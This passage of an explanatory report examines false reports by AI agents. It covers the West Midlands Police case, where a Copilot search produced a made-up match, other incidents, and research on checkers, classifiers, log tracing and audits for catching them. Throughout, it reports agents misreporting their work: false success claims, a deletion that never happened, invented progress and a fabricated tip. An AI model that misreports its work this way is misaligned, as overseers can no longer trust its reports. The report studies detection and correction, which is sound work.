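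The group recommended the ban eight days before it received the report, which makes it less likely that an AI error caused the ban. The briefing on 16 October also did not mention the West Ham match. But Cooke thinks the commanders would have had the report's inaccuracies in mind when they chose their recommendation, and the chair intended to use the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The imaginary match could therefore have helped to keep the ban in place, even if it did little to bring it about.

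The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cites confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about disorder in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played in November 2024, also came from a Copilot query. The committee regards the force's view of that disorder as the main reason for the ban, so these claims may have mattered far more than the report of the match.

The report exaggerated what had happened in Amsterdam in several ways.

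| What the force's report stated | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200, and the force's own records of their briefing said about 2,000 |
| Maccabi fans committed serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers | An official Dutch report recorded one alleged assault on one driver |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group |
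| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Some of these errors can be explained without AI. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that when they mentioned 5,000 officers to the force, they were giving the number they believed Paris had deployed for a different match. Single incidents were reported as several, and one victim was reported as the attacker. Cooke attributes the slant partly to confirmation bias. Tracing each error to its origin is hard because nobody recorded the force's video meeting with the Dutch police, and the officer who attended disposed of his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. With an AI agent's log, someone could at least have compared the email with the conversation.

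The force kept using the report's contents after the meeting. An officer told inspectors that the force had drawn its main messages to the media from the report. In a letter to MPs in November, the force repeated that 500 to 600 Maccabi fans had deliberately targeted Muslim communities, a claim the Dutch police disputed. Its leaders then defended their account of Amsterdam before the committee.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, also told the inspectors and the committee that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. That was also a false report by the standard applied to agents, which ignores intent. Sky Sports reports that Guildford later wrote to the committee to apologize and attributed the imaginary match to Copilot, after he and a colleague had blamed it on a Google search.

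Outsiders started the correction. Someone leaked the report, and in November *The Sunday Times* asked the Dutch police about its contents, parts of which they did not recognize. The force could have checked with the Dutch police itself before submitting a report that used their account.

AP's *UK government urges police official to quit* reports that the Home Secretary told Parliament that Guildford "no longer has my confidence". By February the committee was referring to him as the former chief constable. The police conduct watchdog opened an investigation in January 2026 and was writing to the committee about it in August. The force's acting head acknowledged that its approach had damaged relations with the Jewish community. Most of these consequences followed from the ban, the exaggerations and a failure to consult local Jewish representatives in time, so the Copilot search was only partly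 to blame, though removing the West Ham sentence on 23 October would have taken a few seconds.

### Why these cases are known

In all six cases, someone eventually checked the statement against evidence other than another statement. Lemkin tried the restore and Ratliff inspected the work. The AI Village's staff had Heifer's actual replies. Researchers looked at the mail server, Anthropic examined what its model had done, and journalists called Amsterdam. These cases are weak evidence of how often false reports come to light, because one that nobody checked this way could not have become a known case.

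Catalogues of incidents have the same limitation and others. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, contains 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. A careless misreading such as Sonnet 4.5's would not clearly qualify, and the catalogue can't include the number of tasks in which nothing went wrong.

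Selection can also create a false link between how far a report travels and how much harm it does. Suppose 100 false reports stay with the person who asked for the work, another 100 go through several handovers, and 10 in each group do serious damage. Those in the first group are easy to notice, so all 100 are found. In the second group, people investigate only after serious damage, so they find only those 10. Among the known cases, 10% of the reports that stayed with the requester and 100% of those that were handed on did serious damage, although the true rate was 10% in both groups.

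The bias can also go in the opposite direction. After a false report has been passed on many times, people may notice the damage without connecting it to an AI system. If nobody at West Midlands Police had told the inspectors about Copilot, the imaginary match would probably have been attributed to a bad Google search.

### Distance and cost across the cases

The police case had the longest chain and the most expensive correction, which fits the idea that false reports cost more the more times they are passed on. But it also had the highest stakes, the most public decision and the most hostile scrutiny, and no other case is similar enough to show what would have happened with fewer handovers.

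Elapsed time doesn't explain the difference in harm between the two cases. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip 81 days after the model submitted it, and Cooke published the origin of the West Ham match 82 days after the meeting that received the report. By then the tip had led to no police action, but the report had shaped public statements and evidence to Parliament.

The police case does suggest that handovers might make a false report harder to correct, apart from any delay they cause. Each senior person who repeated the force's account acquired a reason to defend it, because correcting it meant correcting them as well. A wrong search result embarrasses nobody until someone has presented it as intelligence. But one case can't establish that handovers have this effect.

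False reports could lead to serious losses or become exaggerated without being passed from one agent to another. Lemkin could have given up a whole database because he believed one agent, and the AI Village's models exaggerated their claims about their puzzle game without a false premise from a colleague. The claim about Heifer passed through several agents but apparently changed nobody's decision, so a long route did not guarantee harm.

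Six cases can show that these things happen, but not how often, and they differ too much to isolate the effect of distance.

| Case | False statement | True state | Handovers | Who relied on it, and what they did | Who found out, and how | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | A rollback cannot restore the data | The rollback worked | None | Nobody for long; Lemkin tested it | Lemkin, by trying a rollback | One restore, a refund and product changes |
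| Agents of Chaos | The agent deleted the secret | The email was still on the mail server | None | The person who asked for the deletion had only the agent's word | Researchers, from the state of the mailbox | The agent's email setup needed repair |
| HurumoAI | Mobile performance is up 40% | Nobody had done any development | One, through the agent's memory | Agents recalled inventions as fact; no outside action known | Ratliff, by checking the work | Constant checking by Ratliff |
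| AI Village | Heifer validated the tool | Heifer declined twice | One to the other agents, then one to each email's recipient | Agents repeated it in tens of emails; no charity is known to have acted | Project staff, from emails and memory files | A ban on unsolicited email |
| Philadelphia tip | The sender saw someone near the scene | A model made up the sighting | None; a spam filter stopped it | Nobody; the police took no action | Anthropic, 72 days later | A review, a records search and internet access turned off for evaluations |
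| West Midlands Police | Maccabi played West Ham in 2023 | There was no such match | At least two, from the search to the police report to the advisory group | The group received it as a basis for reconsidering a ban, which stayed in place | Journalists questioned the report; inspectors traced the match to Copilot | Two inquiries, a conduct investigation and the chief constable's apology |

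## Tests of methods for catching and correcting false reports

Each false statement in the six cases was easy to disprove once someone looked in the right place. But a company whose agents close thousands of tickets can't investigate every one by hand, so researchers have built automatic checks. These differ mainly in whether they examine the wording of the report, the record of the agent's actions, or the system the agent worked on.

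### Reading the report

Advani studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark that compares the company's database at the end of each conversation with the state it should be in. The agents came from eight model families and failed 1,730 times. They claimed success in 616 of those failures (36%), or about one in 16 of all conversations.

False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. That check may explain the low telecom figure, but the evidence comes from one domain with 15 false successes, and telecom tasks could differ in other ways. Across models, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action must have worked instead of checking.

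In AppWorld, agents write "success" or "fail" to a database. The two agent designs that ever wrote "fail" still wrote "success" in 75.8% of their failed runs that had a status. Another 1,042 runs by these designs stopped without writing a status. If all of those failed too, the share of failed runs marked "success" drops to about 49%. The agents used old models such as GPT-4o.

Advani then had five language models read tau2-bench conversations and judge whether the agent had completed the task. Advani scored the judges by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. No judge scored above 0.65, even with a checklist or the full task specification.

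Confident language seems to have misled the judges, who were more suspicious of agents that admitted failure than of agents that falsely claimed success. But it can't be the whole explanation, because removing the agent's closing message raised the best judge's score only from 0.58 to 0.64. On AppWorld, where the judges saw a list of actions with no closing message, the best score was 0.54. The judges there tended to take a long list of actions as a sign of success, even if the agent had only looked things up.

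A much simpler program did better, scoring 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. It counts the words and two-word phrases in a conversation, gives more weight to rarer ones, and learns from labelled examples which ones tend to accompany false success. It takes about a millisecond per conversation, compared with four seconds for a judge.

| Share of conversations flagged for review | False successes the classifier found | False successes the best judge found | Classifier's flags that were right |
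|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 6% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 13% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 25% | 31% |

Advani concludes that the classifier finds 4 to 8 times as many false successes as the judge for the same review effort. The comparison somewhat favors the classifier, because the published figures imply that about 7% of the conversations in its test were false successes, compared with about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of conversations would have found only 22% of the false successes. Adjusting the judge's results to the share of false successes in the classifier's test still leaves the classifier finding roughly 3 to 7 times as many.

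But a classifier like this learns how false reports are usually worded, not whether the refund exists, so it will miss a false report worded like a true one. In a small test, Advani had a model rewrite 50 honest admissions of failure as confident but false claims of success. The classifier's verdict changed to "false success" in only 10 cases. It missed the other 40, except any it had already flagged before the rewrite.

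Wording also varies between jobs. A classifier trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored at most about 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new job raised the score of the simplest version to between 0.79 and 0.83. Somebody has to find out what really happened in each conversation to label it, so the company needs a more reliable check before it can train the classifier.

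### Reading the record of the agent's actions

An agent can mislead more easily with its closing message than with a log of its actions. Advani's classifier for AppWorld used only the sequence of actions and scored 0.95. The agents that falsely claimed success had typically looked up a lot of information without changing anything.

The 0.95 score is less useful than it sounds, because the AppWorld test separated false successes from honest failures. A manager can already do that by reading the status field, which says "success" for the false successes and "fail" for the honest failures. A manager needs to separate false successes from real ones, and the score doesn't measure that.

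To check one sentence of a report against a long log, a reviewer first has to find the relevant actions. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that organizes the log to help with this. It runs alongside a coding agent and keeps unaltered copies of the messages, commands and results. A language model groups these records into steps, such as a command with its output, and the steps into phases, such as inspecting data or testing. It then links files to the steps that produced them and the tests that checked them, and links each claim in the final report to its supporting evidence. A reviewer can start from a claim and follow the links back to the original records. In the migration, a reviewer who started from "checked" would look for a comparison of the two databases and find none.

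Kim and colleagues demonstrated LEDGER on two tasks, analyzing air-quality data and writing a new function for a software library. They did not measure how many false claims reviewers catch with it or how much time it saves. The language model can add a link that the records don't justify, which would make an unsupported claim look supported. The reviewer therefore still has to open the records.

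*Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) tested a related method on 2,335 claims from three fact-checking collections. An agent compared each claim with a packet of evidence. It sent back for review 1,270 of the 1,435 claims with missing, mixed or contradictory evidence (89%), but also 295 of the 900 supported claims (33%). Most of the claims in this test had problems. If only 5% did, the same rates would produce about 44 correct warnings and 311 false alarms per 1,000 claims.

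A report can also cite a log entry that doesn't support its claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this research, distinguishes between citing a source, citing a relevant source and citing one that supports the claim. "Records copied, see log line 4,012" would pass a careless check if line 4,012 existed and mentioned records, even if it didn't show that they were copied.

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording why an agent came to accept a statement. The system stores each belief with its strength, its uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of the source and a score for how open it is to manipulation. A filter blocks belief changes supported by little evidence. The system also gives less weight to agreement between agents whose information may come from the same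 source, which would help with shared-source checks. For the storage team, such a record would show that "migration done" was based on one closed ticket.

Most of the design by Li, Wang and colleagues is still a proposal. They ran simulations and tested small prototypes against deception and attacks on agents' tools. In 400 attack cases, the share in which the agent chose the attacker's tool fell from 6.5% to zero. They did not test the design on false reports about work.

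All of these methods depend on the log, so they miss a false report that agrees with it, such as the one about the useless database routine.

### Checking the system itself

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, compared checkers that examine different things. Their program, SAURON, looks up relevant parts of both the log and the final state of the system. A separate step compares each finding with its source before the finding can count towards the verdict. The researchers made 637 pairs of runs from a personal-assistant agent, each with one clean run and one containing a planted fault, such as a made-up claim or a change that never took effect. All the checkers used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

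| Checker | What it examined besides the agent's final reply | Faulty runs it flagged | Clean runs it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | Nothing | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric, with the log | Log | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf | System | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf, with the log | System and log | 74% | 7% |
| SAURON | System and log | 97% | 2% |

The checker that read only the final reply did worse than guessing, although it used a much newer model than Advani's judges. Access to both sources wasn't enough either. When the fault was an action that silently failed to change anything, Gandalf with the log flagged clean runs slightly more often than faulty ones. SAURON separated the two perfectly because it compared what the agent did with what changed.

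The faults were artificial, and the team that chose them also built SAURON. The gap was smaller on 100 ordinary tasks that people had graded, where SAURON's F1 score was 0.96, compared with 0.92 for Gandalf and 0.65 for Autorubric, both without the log. In the test with planted faults, SAURON cost about 21 cents and took 30 seconds per run.

A company can check the migration without a language model, first by counting the records in both databases. If the old database holds 200,000 customer records and the new one holds 199,400, then 600 are missing and the ticket is false.

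The second step is to compare the contents of a sample, because a record can arrive with an empty address or the wrong date even when the counts match. If 1% of the records are damaged, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 20 records in the database are damaged, the chance is about 3%. Comparing every record is probably worth the computing time before a deletion that nobody can undo.

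The third step is to block the deletion command until the comparison passes. A dashboard warning is weaker because people and agents can ignore it, and Xie and colleagues' filter protected results only when it could block messages.

*Task-State Governance* (2026) adds two requirements. The check should confirm that the agent made the change, because the desired state may have existed beforehand. If the new database already held a test copy with 200,000 old records, the counts would match even if the agent had copied nothing. The check should also confirm that nothing else, such as customers' marketing preferences, changed.

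### Who should write the check

*Task-State Governance* also says that an agent should never certify its own work. An agent that misunderstood the task could build the same misunderstanding into its check. If it wrongly left out customers with no recent orders, it might also leave them out when counting the customers in both databases, and find that the numbers matched.

A separate checker can make the same mistake. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent 108 long computer tasks and had a second agent inspect the saved results. The second agent saw the original instructions and the computer, but nothing the first agent had written about its work. In one task, the second agent found that the calendar contained only 8 of 14 events, although a complete file was in the downloads folder.

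This checker was good at finding missing or misplaced results but poor at finding wrong ones. It ultimately accepted 68 of the 76 imperfect results it received, usually because both agents had read the same source in the same way and reached the same wrong value. That figure somewhat understates the checker's usefulness, because the checker also sent 28 tasks back for correction, six of which ended up fully correct. The agent completed 26.9% of tasks with the checker and 23.1% without it.

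Writing the check as a separate program removes some shared errors. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) did this for its own experiments, using a different programming language and none of the original code. But it points out that both programs still depended on the same written specification. If the migration instructions had said "active customers" when the company meant all customers, two independent programmers could both have left out the inactive ones.

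Existing tests may also miss errors. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) made 500 changes to software for a benchmark called AgentMonBench. Each change altered the software's documented behaviour, but every existing test still passed. In one example, a program that should have accepted only exact answers began accepting similar ones. An agent could truthfully report "all tests pass" after such a change. The researchers chose the changes deliberately, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often tests miss such errors.

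They also wrote a new test for each change and confirmed that it passed on the original software and failed on the altered version. A company can test its own checks in the same way, for example by deleting ten records from a trial copy of the new database and seeing whether the comparison fails.

The people who depend on the result are probably the best people to decide what the check should cover. Customer support staff, for example, know which customers called last week and could look them up in the new database without understanding how the agent copied the records.

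### Sampled audits

A company that can't afford a thorough check of every ticket can check a random sample. If 5% of closures are false, the chance that a sample of 60 contains none is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 4.6%. The chance that it contains at least one is therefore:

```
1 - 0.95^60 = 95.4%
```

This assumes that the auditor recognizes every false closure. One who recognizes only 60% of them has an 84% chance of finding any.

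Auditing a sample of closures estimates the rate of false reports but leaves most of them uncorrected. If 50 of 1,000 closures are false, a sample of 60 will contain about three, and the other 47 will stay closed. The estimate is also rough. Three false closures out of 60 suggest a rate of 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. If the sample contains no false closures, the rate could still be just under 5%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, the auditor would have to check about 300 closures and find no false ones.

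Finding one false closure can help the company find others if the cause is something it can search for. If the migration failed because of a date format, the company can look for other migrations with the same error message. But if the agent skipped a step, there may be nothing to search for.

### Correcting what relied on a false report

Suppose someone discovers before the deletion that the migration is incomplete. Reopening the ticket won't change the weekly update or the green light. Finance may have cancelled the old licence, and the support desk may have switched to the new database. The company has to find everything that used the report, mark it as doubtful, and reverse the decisions it still can.

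*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone corrects only the original statement. The researchers gave an AI assistant 24 facts about fictional companies, six of them wrong, and the assistant stored conclusions it drew from these facts. The researchers later corrected the wrong facts. When an outdated conclusion stayed in memory, 90.7% of the assistant's later answers were right, compared with 99.6% when the researchers removed it.

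Outdated conclusions did more damage in a public test that required several lookups in a row. In 38 cases where a correction had made a stored conclusion wrong, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 55.3% of questions correctly with the old conclusion in memory and 92.1% without any stored conclusions.

When the researchers corrected a fact later, the assistant had already drawn more conclusions from it, and correcting the fact alone helped less. This supports the idea that dependent decisions make late corrections harder, at least inside an agent's memory. The delay and the number of conclusions grew together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

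A conclusion that relied on a false statement can still be correct. In the experiment with fictional companies, only about a quarter of the dependent conclusions needed repair. For example, finance might expect to save money on the old software either because the migration is done or because the supplier is withdrawing the product. If the migration isn't done but the supplier really is withdrawing the product, the forecast still holds.

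A language model that recorded which facts supported each conclusion traced only about half of the dependent conclusions in the longest chains, but it reached at least 95% of those that needed repair. The same number of links chosen at random reached about two-thirds. In the lookup test, by contrast, at least 94% of the affected conclusions changed, because each depended on every step before it. Recording the support can also use far more tokens than it saves. In the first experiment, one model used about 100,000 tokens per run to record support, but its records saved only about 2,100 to 2,500 tokens in repairs. Another model used about 12,500 tokens per run for recording.

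*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) proposes keeping any conclusion that still has independent support. Chae and colleagues object that one remaining support may not be enough. If a deletion required both a complete copy and a working backup, the backup alone doesn't justify it once the copy turns out to be incomplete.

The mark should read "unverified" rather than "failed", because without the false ticket the company doesn't know which records arrived. In an example from *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026), two models recognized that they no longer had grounds for a statement but answered that it was false. An agent that made this mistake might copy all the records again and overwrite changes that customers had made since.

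Correcting an agent in conversation does little if its saved notes stay the same. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examines personal agents that save users' mistaken claims in their notes. Taking a claim back in conversation lowered one agent's rate of later failures only from 36.3% to 33.6%. In a related test, two rounds of editing the notes lowered the rate from 35.3% to 29.9%.

Companies can make false reports easier to correct by keeping the sources behind them. According to *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), a correction can't repair a summary that has dropped its source, because there is nothing left to recalculate from. For example, a wrong status light is easier to fix if it links to the ticket and the log than if it shows only a colour.

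Organizations shouldn't count on agents to declare what they relied on. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), agents were told to name any shared belief behind a claim, but those running on the model Qwen named none for 78 claims. Agents in the study also wrote 1,695 false beliefs to shared memory, and nobody corrected any of them. The software allowed corrections, but none of the policies compared withdrew a belief.

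### How far corrections travel

The best counts of how many users a correction reaches come from scientific publishing, where a journal can retract an article but can't change the papers that cite it. The best-known example is the article by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that linked vaccination to autism, which *The Lancet* partially retracted in 2004 and fully retracted in 2010. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* found that 493 of 881 later works citing it (56%) mentioned a retraction. The share rose from 38% in 2005–2010 to 72% in 2011–2018. Corrections to less notorious articles probably reach fewer readers.

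*Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* looked at 792 retracted articles that other researchers had cited and found that 621 (78%) received at least one citation after the retraction. Warning readers doesn't seem to be the usual reason for such citations, though it may explain some of them. Bar-Ilan and Halevi (2017), in *Post retraction citations in context*, read 238 documents that cited retracted articles and found that the vast majority of the citations were positive, despite clear notices on the publisher's website.

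Retracting a paper can reduce its use. *Continued use of retracted papers* describes a study in which 240 of 250 articles were cited less after they were retracted. Articles usually receive fewer citations as they age, so the retractions may not explain all of the decline.

No one appears to have made a similar count for corrections inside companies. A company has some advantages over a journal, since it can change its own dashboard and message everyone who opened it. But if a colleague copied "migration done" into a slide, there is no citation the company can use to trace the copy.

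### Reports from other organizations

A company can't inspect or correct everything when a report comes from outside. Reid and colleagues divide agent systems into three tiers by who can apply controls. In the first, one organization governs every agent, so it can require logs, run state checks and correct any record. In the second, several organizations deploy agents under agreed rules, and none controls the whole system. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

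If a supplier's agent reports that an order has shipped, a company in the second tier could use the agreed rules to demand prompt notice of corrections and access to delivery records, but it would have to negotiate these terms before anything went wrong. In the third tier it may have no such agreement, and its best protection is to rely on what it can check itself, for example by paying only after the goods arrive. The framework helps identify who could act, but it does not test which controls work.

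### The case against checking everything

Checkers also have to process true reports, which usually outnumber false ones. Suppose a company checks 1,000 closures, of which 50 are false, and the checkers perform as they did in Sanayei and colleagues' test with planted faults. SAURON would catch about 48 false closures and raise 19 false alarms. Autorubric would catch 42 and raise about 124 false alarms if it had the log, but would catch about 26 and raise 646 if it read only the final reply. If a person needs 15 minutes to investigate each alarm, correct or false, investigating them all would take about 17 hours with SAURON and 168 hours with the reply-only checker.

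Delays can grow quickly when people do the checking. If 48 tickets arrive each day and a reviewer can properly check 30, the backlog after 20 working days is 360 tickets, or 12 days of work. Customers with valid refunds would have to wait too. The reviewer could clear the queue by approving tickets without reading them, but the company's records would then show careful reviews that never took place.

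Fast automatic checks avoid most of the delay, so a company can run a record count on every migration. Having people review everything makes less sense. If an agent falsely reports that it has updated a help page, fixing the mistake takes about ten minutes. A 15-minute review of every such report would take more time than it saved, even if they were all false.
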